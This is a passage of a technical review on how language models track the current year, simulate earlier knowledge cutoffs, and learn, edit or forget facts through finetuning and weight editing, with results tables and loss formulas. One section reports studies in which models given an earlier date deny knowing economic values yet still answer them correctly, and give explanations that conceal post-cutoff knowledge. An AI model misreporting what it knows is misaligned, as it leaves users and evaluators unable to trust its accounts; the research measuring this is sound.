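| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
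| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The system prompt results come from a copy trained with the line "The current year is 2023" throughout SFT. Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the prompt set that copy's stated year correctly in 94.6% of cases and its verb year in 1.7%. With ordinary SFT, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The verb year stayed between 2019 and 2030 in both copies. A model told the year is 2041 will therefore give 2041 as the date but will probably still write "In 2030 there will be".

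SFT on shifted data matched the verb year exactly for one target, 2029, and came within three years for 2017 and 2041. The 2017 result is weak evidence of any effect, because the verb year was 2020 both for that target and for the three earlier ones. The forward shifts look more like a real effect, but the tense probabilities behind them fit the target years badly. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this fit by cross-entropy, where lower is better. The copies aimed at 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored between 0.81 and 1.52, which is worse than the 0.69 a model would score by giving both tenses equal probability for every year, assuming natural logarithms.

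Each edit changed only the year it was aimed at. Editing the verb year brought it within six years of the target in all eight cases, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers do not report making both edits to the same copy of the model.

They also tried the system prompt on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, including these six:

| Model | Stated year correct | Verb year correct |
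|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In most of these models the verb year still tends not to follow the prompt, but less uniformly than in OLMo 2 1B. The largest Qwen model got the verb year exactly right for over half the target years. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures. The training experiments used only OLMo 2 1B, so it remains unclear how far finetuning could move the verb year in a large model.

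### The verb year is a poor guide to a model's facts

A model can have a recent verb year and still give old facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, in three wordings each. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%, even though their verbs switch in 2023 and 2024. After SFT, the models gave the current answer for 25% of the prompts and declined to answer 54%.

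The tense signal also disappears when the prompt names an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the models preferred a past-tense verb, although those Games took place in 2026 and the models' training data ended in 2023. The verb year therefore reflects a learned link between numbers and tenses, not knowledge of what has happened. Finetuning may fail to change it because the pretraining text contains far more examples of verbs with years than of any one fact, so the model's facts may still change even when its verb year doesn't.

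### Asking a model to act as if its cutoff were earlier

A prompt can also tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier than it did. Researchers who study forecasting would find this useful, because they could test a model's predictions on past events without waiting for new ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the idea on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with three kinds of question:

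- *Facts that changed.* With a cutoff of 1956, the answer to whether women may compete in Olympic shooting events should be "No". The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.
- *Words that are new or have changed meaning.* With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70%, but any shift towards the older meaning counted, however small.
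- *Consequences of later events.* With a cutoff of 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics take place should answer 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. The success rate was only about 19.2%.

The third kind is harder because the question doesn't mention the event that the model has to ignore. Reasoning models did much better on it. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 12–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

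Better prompts help too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts, with their years, before answering. On a filtered version of the third set, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before it. Their method raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer here is always "No", so a model that answered "No" every time would score 100%. A fuller test would include events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still answers "Yes" for those.

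### Changing the claim without changing the knowledge

Even when a model follows the instruction, later knowledge can affect its answers. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 facts about American prices, interest rates and other economic figures. They asked models to predict each value and report whether they already knew it, then asked again, telling them to answer as of the end of the previous month.

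| Model | Claims to know the value, without → with the date | Correct value, without → with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Guessing would give about 27% on the questions used to measure accuracy. The stated date changed how three of the four models described their answers, but had almost no effect on the answers themselves. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" it correctly to the cent from four options.

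A model's answers about what it knows can also be wrong when the prompt contains no date. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for values dated after mid-2021, but it still answered that it knew many of the values dated up to early 2023.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar leak in forecasting. Nine models gave probabilities for events from before and after their cutoffs. With no instruction, they did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

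The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, had 0.204. On events after both cutoffs, the two models were about equally accurate. Reading the models' explanations would rarely have exposed the problem, because over 98% of them mentioned nothing from after the pretended cutoff.

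In this study, the three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Differences between the tests may explain this. Gao and colleagues count it as a success when a reasoning model uses the four-year cycle to work out that the Olympics should fall in 2020. A forecast can't be worked out this way, so even a small influence from the known outcome improves the score.

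### Finetuning on old writing

Finetuning on a small amount of dated text can make a model write in the style of another era. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, finetuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, gave the output much the same dates as genuine passages from those years. When the researchers instead prompted GPT-4o with the date and up to 20 sample passages, its output still looked like twenty-first-century writing.

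Human experts were fooled less often. Given one genuine passage and three generated ones, they picked the genuine one as authentic 56% of the time and the finetuned model's passage 30% of the time. The finetuned models in that test were each trained on only about 200 passages.

Sounding like a period is also different from having its knowledge. In *Chronologic*, finetuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 1831 to 1930 reduced the average error in the apparent date of its writing from 27.5 years to 2.9. Its score on knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 68.9 to 62.7, a drop that could be due to chance, but its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Newer models need less help with style, and GPT-6 Astra came within about four years with only a prompt. Because the questions specify a historical setting, these results measure how well a model imitates a requested period,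 not which year it treats as the present by default.

### What this means for target-year finetuning

A finetuned model may answer questions correctly for 2022 without consistently treating 2022 as the current year. Zhao and colleagues' training examples leave out the year, so they teach the model to name Conte as the coach but not to say that the year is 2022. Such a model might name the right coach but give the wrong date, or use the future tense for something that has already happened. Zhao and colleagues did not test for either error.

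The experiments on OLMo 2 don't show whether target-year finetuning would change what year the model takes it to be, because they changed the years in the training text and kept the names, while target-year finetuning changes the names and keeps the years. A developer would have to check the stated year, the choice of tense and the facts separately. Including the date in the system prompt both during and after SFT should help the model state the right year, but it may still give facts that don't match that year, as often happened in Phan and Nguyen's tests on Vietnam's provinces.

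## How can training add facts from after the cutoff?

Developers can train new facts into a model, but one article per fact is rarely enough. The most successful methods first use another language model to turn the new documents into much more text, with more variety. Even then, a model that can reproduce a new fact often can't use it to answer a question that takes more than one step. Editing the weights directly takes seconds per fact, but an ordinary edit tends to replace the old answer even for years when it was correct.

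### Why adding a fact is harder than eliciting one

Target-year finetuning could be brief because it drew on names the model had already learned. A model whose data ended in January 2026 has no link between Roberto De Zerbi and the Tottenham job, so training has to create one, usually from far less text than the model was trained on about Pochettino.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact to learn it. In small experiments, models have learned facts from fewer statements by seeing them repeatedly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, from ten differently worded sentences per fact. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. A partly trained model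 might therefore answer yes to "Is De Zerbi Tottenham's head coach?" but fail to name him when asked who the coach is. The training loss can fall steadily during this period, so a developer has to ask the model questions to find out whether it has learned the fact.

### Training on the new documents

The simplest route is continued pretraining on the new documents as they are. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. The texts were obscure rather than new, but they pose the same problem as recent news because each fact appears only a few times. Before this training, the model correctly answered 39.5% of 4,609 four-option questions about the texts, where guessing would give 25%. Training lowered its score. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating a narrow set of texts so much harmed the model's general command of English,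 and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways.

### Training on questions and answers

A developer can also train the model on questions and answers that a language model has written about the documents. This resembles how people will use the model, and it can work well on short texts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, had Qwen2.5 7B write questions and answers about 200 Wikipedia passages, then trained the same model on 120 million tokens of them. Its accuracy on 974 test questions, without access to the passages, rose from 31.3% to 89.6%.

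Training on generated questions and answers covers only the facts that the questions address. The passages were short, so the questions probably covered most of what was on the test. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used longer texts, Llama 3 8B scored 52.3% after training on questions and answers alone and 57.0% after training on a more varied mix of texts from the same generator.

### Rewriting the documents many times

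EntiGraph, Yang and colleagues' method, produces varied text by writing about the links between the things that a document mentions:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its main people, places and concepts.
2. For pairs and triplets from that list, it writes a new text about how they relate to each other in the document.
3. The target model trains on all these texts by next-word prediction, with some older web text mixed in as replay.

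This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million and raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each doubling of the amount of text added about the same number of points. Simply rewording the documents helped less and gave diminishing returns.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model. Suppose that a language model learns only the links it reads, and that the original documents state a share *p* of all possible links between pairs of things. In each round, the generator picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated links joins the two, it writes out the connection, and the model learns it. After *t* rounds, the share of links that the model knows is approximately

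*p* + *C*(1 − Σₖ *μ*(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)*ᵗ*).

Here *C* depends on how many pairs a chain can join, *a*ₖ is the chance per round of learning a link of type *k*, and *μ*(*k*) is the share of links of that type. The curve rises quickly and then flattens, and it fits the measured scores closely. It can't rise above *p* + *C*, because rewriting the documents can't add facts that don't follow from them.

SPA, a simpler method from Tang and colleagues, uses seven fixed instructions, such as to explain the text as a teacher would, work out its implications or write a discussion between two readers. It reached 57.0% on Yang and colleagues' questions, about the same as EntiGraph, with a generator that costs roughly a fiftieth as much.

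The amount of text mattered more than the choice of method. On the Wikipedia passages, five generated texts per passage gave 58.2% accuracy and 27 gave 70.7%. With 3,200 texts per passage, SPA reached 91.3%, almost the 91.4% that the model scored without this training when it was given the passages. Plain rewording reached 86.9% at that scale, so Yang and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about it, at least for short texts. But at that scale the training text was about 4,000 times as long as the original passages.

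Two other papers look for more efficient ways to use the documents. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) favours blog posts, question-and-answer threads and textbook chapters about academic, legal and medical documents over paraphrases of those documents. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts part of the input during continued pretraining. This partly replaces paraphrases, but the two work best together.

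### The Tottenham example

Suppose a developer uses generated text to bring a model with a January 2026 cutoff up to April 2026. The source is an article reporting that Roberto De Zerbi is Tottenham's head coach. The generator might produce sentences such as "De Zerbi was in charge at Spurs by April 2026", "The club that De Zerbi coaches is Tottenham Hotspur" and "Tottenham's head coach, De Zerbi, is Italian." The developer would then need at least three test questions:

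| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer that should change | Who is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur? | Roberto De Zerbi |
| The answer that should not change | Who was Tottenham's head coach in January 2026? | Thomas Frank |
| A question that needs both facts | Which countries do Tottenham's current head coach and its coach in January 2026 come from? | Italy and Denmark |

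The answer to the last question helps show what went wrong. If the model answers "Italy and Italy", it has probably applied the new fact to both dates. "Denmark and Denmark" suggests that the model never learned the new fact, or that it learned to state the fact but can't use it here.

Davidson and colleagues tested part of this by teaching models an invented fact, then replacing the answer in every training sentence and continuing training. The models gave the new answer when asked to produce one, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted both the old and the new. Such a model would name De Zerbi when asked who Tottenham's head coach is, but would also answer yes when asked whether it is Frank. Its training text would not include the fact that Frank had left. Ordinary news often leaves this out too, since an article about a new coach need not mention the old one.

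### SYNAPSE: training on preferred and rejected answers

Tests of new facts often use real news, which soon enters the training data of later models. Others use invented changes to well-known facts, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, but these contradict much else that a model has learned. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with ParallelEvents, a set of 41 fictional events dated from 2030 to 2035, including natural disasters, a British general election and the 2034 football World Cup. Language models drafted each event as a network of linked facts, modelled on Wikidata entries for real events, and human checkers corrected about 35% of the people, places and other items.

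The test has three kinds of question. Single-step questions ask for one new fact, and multi-step questions require a chain of about three facts on average. Causal questions ask about an unstated but likely consequence of an event, such as its effect on local business.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a training method, SYNAPSE:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news-style articles about each event, and the target model trains on them by next-word prediction.
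2. GPT-4.1 writes questions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The preferred reply usually reasons its way to the right answer. The rejected one gives an outdated answer, an invented answer or a needless refusal. In 40% of the pairs the question is unanswerable, and the preferred reply declines to answer.
3. The model trains on these pairs, and then on about as many general-purpose pairs, which help to preserve its other abilities.

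The second and third steps use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a question *x* with preferred reply *y*₊ and rejected reply *y*₋, training minimises

−log σ( *β* [ log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and *β* is 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. A small SFT term also rewards the preferred reply directly. SFT alone shows a model only the right answer, while DPO also trains it away from particular wrong ones.

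To see what each part contributes, Zheng and colleagues added 150 facts to Llama 3.1 8B in several ways:

| Training | All questions | Single-step | Multi-step | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 70.5% | 80.3% | 42.6% | 84.0% |
| SFT on the preferred replies only | 65.2% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 81.0% |
| Preference pairs only | 70.5% | 87.5% | 30.7% | 85.0% |
| Articles and preference pairs | 82.2% | 91.4% | 54.5% | 96.0% |
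| The same, with general pairs added | 85.6% | 95.4% | 61.4% | 95.0% |

Training on articles worked about as well as SFT for single facts and was much better preparation for combining facts. However, after training on articles, the model declined only 1.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 83% before training.

Larger updates were less successful. With 542 facts, the full method scored 73.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, 64.9% on Olmo 3 7B and 79.1% on Gemma 3 4B. Generating the text for an update of that size took about 18 hours, and training took another eight. *PASTA* (2026) uses a similar combination of paraphrases, generated questions and preference training, in repeated rounds.

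Zheng and colleagues also compared SYNAPSE with SFT by the change in loss on each answer, which is the loss after training minus the loss before. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a negative change means the answer became more probable.

| | SFT | SYNAPSE |
|---|---|---|
| New facts: average change in loss | +0.09 | −1.46 |
| New facts: answers that became more probable | 26.2% | 93.8% |
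| Old facts: average change in loss | +0.81 | +0.47 |
| Old facts: answers that became less probable | 94.7% | 68.9% |

An arrow in the paper's table marks higher values as better for new facts, but the definition and the percentages show that lower is better. SYNAPSE made the typical token of a new answer about 4.3 times as probable as before, while SFT made it slightly less probable. Both methods weakened the model's knowledge of 151 older facts about real events, which it had known with confidence. The typical token of an old answer kept about 63% of its probability after SYNAPSE and 44% after SFT.

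The advantage on new facts may be smaller than it looks. The 500 questions came from the training data, so they don't test new wordings. Some of the gain may also come from learning the fixed phrases that begin many preferred replies.

SYNAPSE might make a model worse at recalling replaced facts when asked about the past, a risk that Zheng and colleagues did not test. In the Tottenham example, "Thomas Frank" would be a rejected reply to the undated question. Rejecting it is right for the present, but the training might also make the model less likely to name Frank when asked about January 2026. ParallelEvents has no dated questions about replaced facts that would test for this.

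### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing needs no collection of articles. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats part of a layer as a kind of lookup table. A vector *k*, which represents the subject, goes in, and a vector *v*, which carries information about the subject, comes out. To make De Zerbi the answer for Tottenham, an editor works in two stages:

1. It starts from the model's current vector *v*₀ at the last token of "Tottenham Hotspur" and searches for a change *δ* that makes "Roberto De Zerbi" probable. It minimises −log P(new answer | prompt) + Ω(*δ*), where Ω penalises large changes and side effects.
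2. It adds a matrix Δ*W* to the layer's weights, so that *k* now produces *v*₀ + *δ*.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes two later methods that extend ROME, which edits one fact at a time in one layer. MEMIT edits many facts together and spreads the changes over several middle layers. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change Δ*W* to directions that should leave the output for a chosen set of other facts unchanged.

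Editing methods did very badly on new events. When they were used to add 542 facts from ParallelEvents to Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEMIT scored below 10% and AlphaEdit below 2%. Zheng and colleagues blame the many unfamiliar names, since editing works by changing what a model associates with a subject it already knows. A change of coach at a famous club should therefore be easier to add. But updates rarely come one at a time, and *RAG or Learning?* warns that repeated edits can interfere with each other.

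A plain edit also overwrites history. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found that in the layers where editors usually work, Llama 3 8B represents a subject almost identically whether the prompt names an old year or a new one. Call the two inputs *k*ₒₗ𝒹 and *k*ₙₑ𝓌. Then

‖Δ*W* *k*ₙₑ𝓌 − Δ*W* *k*ₒₗ𝒹‖ ≤ ‖Δ*W*‖ · ‖*k*ₙₑ𝓌 − *k*ₒₗ𝒹‖ ≈ 0.

The edit therefore has nearly the same effect for both years, and pushes the model towards De Zerbi even when the question is about January 2026. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that a better optimiser could not overcome. This claim seems too strong, because Niwa and colleagues found that the subject's tokens do carry some information about the year, and a large Δ*W* can magnify a small difference.

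### Editors that keep the past answer

*History Matters* (2023) defined the task of updating a fact in a model while keeping the old version. It attaches a start and an end date to both the old and the new answer, and the edited model should give the right answer for each period. The paper's method, METO, includes these dates in the edits.

PRISM Edit instead looks for one vector that works for every date and relies on the model's later layers to pick the right answer. It chooses *δ* to minimise

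*L*(new answer, new date) + 2*L*(old answer, old date) + 2*L*(new answer, no date) + Ω(*δ*),

where each *L* is the negative log-probability of that answer to that prompt. The third term makes the new answer the default.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real changes from Wikidata, including changes of head coach. For methods that ignore dates, they entered the old and new answers as two separate edits.

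| Llama 3 8B | New answer, dated | New answer, undated | Old answer, dated | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 9.2% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 14.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| METO | 30.5% | 20.4% | 39.7% | 13.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 34.1% | 49.6% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit did best, but it got both dated answers right for little more than a third of the changes. The model had known only 15.7% of the old answers beforehand, so most of the 60.8% must be history that the edit taught rather than preserved. The main tests also involved only two answers per subject, too few to cover Frank, Tudor and De Zerbi.

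Another way to preserve a model's older knowledge is to leave its weights unchanged. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) stores dated facts in an external graph, which the model uses when it answers.

### Can the model use the new fact in other ways?

Edited models are less accurate when a question is reworded. PRISM Edit's score fell from 59.2% to 48.1% for new answers and from 60.8% to 51.1% for old ones. AlphaEdit's score for new answers fell from 43.6% to 32.2%. Models trained on varied text do better, as Tang and colleagues' results with unseen questions show.

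A model that learns "Tottenham's head coach is De Zerbi" may be unable to answer the reversed question, "Which club does De Zerbi coach?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed such questions even with 16 attempts at each. Training it to propose candidate answers and check them against its own knowledge helped, but it still did worse than a model with the documents in its prompt.

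Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model can answer reversed questions only if training has made it predict the name that is the answer. The model then seems to store the two directions as separate facts. A developer should therefore include sentences in which "Tottenham" comes after "De Zerbi" as well as before it. Generated rewordings can easily supply both orders, but a set of questions that all ask for the coach would not. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes adding statements that link each name only to itself, and gives a theoretical argument that this lets a model learn the reverse direction. A ROME-style edit depends on the subject's name, so an edit to "Tottenham Hotspur" probably won't help much with a question that mentions only De Zerbi.

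The gap between stating a fact and using it is largest on multi-step questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) finetuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on changed facts. The models then recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only 30% of questions that needed one as an intermediate step, such as "Which country does Tottenham's head coach come from?" The original models correctly answered 51–54% of the same kind of question from their own knowledge.

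Shi traced the failure to the middle layers. There, the phrase "Tottenham's head coach" has to produce roughly the same internal state as the name "De Zerbi", so that the second step can look up his country. Finetuning mostly changes the model's final output and leaves this earlier state much as it was. When Shi copied in the state that the right name produces, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the training method, so the model could evidently do the second step once it had the right input.

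Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a training term that pulls the phrase's internal state towards the state for the name:

‖*h*(phrase) − *e*(name)‖² / ‖*e*(name)‖².

A second term keeps the corresponding phrases for other subjects where they were. This raised accuracy on the two-step questions to 62–71%.

Training on multi-step examples gives less consistent results. It scored well above ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), but Shi's version of the method reached only 34–38% on the two-step questions.

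AlphaEdit did better there, scoring 46–53%, but only when the question named the subject of the edited fact. AlphaEdit scored 2–12% on questions like "Who coaches the club that Harry Kane left in 2023?", where the model has to work out that the club is Tottenham. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) nearly doubled ROME's accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 points, by writing the same fact into several layers.

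Shi's tests required an immediate answer. A model that first writes down that the coach is De Zerbi can then recall his country as a separate step. SYNAPSE trains models to reason this way, but with 542 new facts they answered only 35–50% of the multi-step questions correctly.

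## Which older facts does updating damage, and what protects them?

When a model learns new facts, it starts making mistakes about some it already knew. Facts it only partly knew and facts about things similar to those in the new facts are affected most. Some of the loss is reversible, because the facts remain in the weights although the model no longer produces them. Developers can prevent much of the damage by penalising changes in the model's output or by mixing old text into the update. Nearly all the tests of these protections used facts that had not changed, so it is less clear what protects facts that newer ones have replaced.

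### Errors caused by learning unknown facts

Many researchers suspected that finetuning a model on answers it does not know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-M, a Google model. They asked it each question several times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered:

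- *Highly known:* the model's top answer is correct every time.
- *Maybe known:* its top answer is correct with some prompts but not others.
- *Weakly known:* its top answer is never correct, but the right one sometimes appears when it samples less probable answers.
- *Unknown:* the right answer never appears.

The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its errors on facts it already knew rose roughly in proportion. After finetuning on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly if training stopped early, but 55.8% if training continued until it had learned its examples.

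Gekhman and colleagues proposed stopping training early, filtering out facts the model doesn't know, or changing the answers for those facts to "I don't know". All three protect old knowledge by having the model learn fewer new facts. This approach suits target-year finetuning, and Zhao and colleagues' short training on partly known facts already resembles it, but it doesn't help a developer who has to add facts.

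The 2024 experiments covered a single model, but other researchers have since found the same effect elsewhere. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues studied it with a controlled set of biographies, using both reasoning tasks and plain questions.

### Adding facts with less damage

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to add facts without this cost. They used real facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, and divided them into three sets for the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

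- 8,000 highly known facts to train on, which teach the model the question format.
- 8,000 unknown facts to train on, which show how well it learns new ones.
- A held-out set of highly known facts that never appear in training, which shows what it forgets.

Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% within one or two passes through the training data, as the model got used to the format. It then fell to 78.0% as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on the known facts ended at 95.8%, so the damage comes from the unknown facts rather than from finetuning itself.

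Their remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of it.
3. Train the model on both sets, minimising

*L*(answers) + *λ* · KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*).

Here *p*₀ and *p* are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training give to the next token. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. The team set *λ* to 1 and sharpened both sets of probabilities slightly before comparing them.

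| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same, stronger for weights that seem important (EWC) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
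| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduces new learning by about one point and prevents most of the forgetting. Limiting how far the weights move helps much less. Training only the attention weights (last row) is useful for elicitation because the model learns the question format but almost no new facts, and so forgets little. The restriction seems to have to be tighter for larger models, with training limited to a single type of attention weight.

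In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, standard SFT reduced held-out accuracy to 85–86%, compared with about 95% with self-distillation. It reduced accuracy more on "maybe known" facts, from about 63% to 45% in Llama and from 68% to 49% in Qwen, while self-distillation kept both models at 62–65%. This group probably includes facts that few articles mention or that became true shortly before the cutoff. A developer who checks only famous facts after an update will therefore underestimate the damage.

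The results were different for weakly known facts. The small model got 15–17% of them right before training, about 14% after standard SFT, and only 4–5% after training on highly known facts alone. Target-year finetuning on the questions a model answers best could also lower its accuracy on weakly known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, in which facts appear only in passing. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the best held-out accuracy reached in any run, and self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it. However, the test had only 229 questions, and standard SFT lost only 2.6 points compared with the model before this training.

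### Why similar facts suffer most

Learning new facts might cause forgetting because the model learns to always give some answer, because it runs out of capacity, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To find out which, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

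The model learned both the realistic names and the codes completely, but a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of answering or a lack of room in the model, both kinds should have lowered accuracy about equally. Replacing pieces of the realistic names with bits of code reduced the damage. With 10,000 facts, accuracy dropped 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for pure codes.

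Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix. Each subject has a vector *k*, its key, and each answer has a vector *u*. A training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* to an old question by approximately

*η* ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ · ⟨*k*ₙₑ𝓌, *k*ₒₗ𝒹⟩,

where *η* is the learning rate, *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A code overlaps with hardly anything.

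The chance of forgetting a particular fact is then roughly a decreasing function of

*m* / (*η* √(*S* / *d*)),

where *m* is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival before training, *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects, and *d* is the number of dimensions. This would explain why half-known facts go first, since their lead is small. The formula is an idealisation, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which facts suffer more, not by how much.

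A model that is nearly full can still lose older knowledge for lack of room. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models with 6 million weights mostly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model that had read 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, given a penalty like the one above, but one that had read 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by losing English. The result with the invented places is consistent with this because those facts take up little room. A million place–country pairs need at most about 40 million bits, while a model with 1.5 billion weights can hold at least 3 billion, based on an estimated 2–4 bits per weight.

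The overlap account implies that teaching a model about a batch of new football managers endangers what it knows about other clubs' managers more than what it knows about chemistry. For example, the model could lose the fact that Guardiola manages Manchester City, even though that fact did not change. The name of Tottenham Hotspur's previous manager should be at greater risk, because the old and new facts share a subject and so overlap almost completely. None of the new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' study replaced an old one, so they did not test this case.

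### Do errors spread along links between facts?

With the invented places, updating damaged facts of the same kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, asked whether damage also spreads between different kinds of fact that share a person, place or thing. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 such entities, and checked every fact against Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and the distance between facts further apart is measured along the chain of neighbours that links them.

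For each test, the researchers trained a model on a false answer to one question, such as Lyon as the capital of France. The training data had 150 questions about that fact, plus 400 about distant facts and 100 on other topics to limit side effects. The researchers then asked the model about facts one to five steps away, counting only those it had answered correctly before training. The flip rate is the share of these that it then got wrong.

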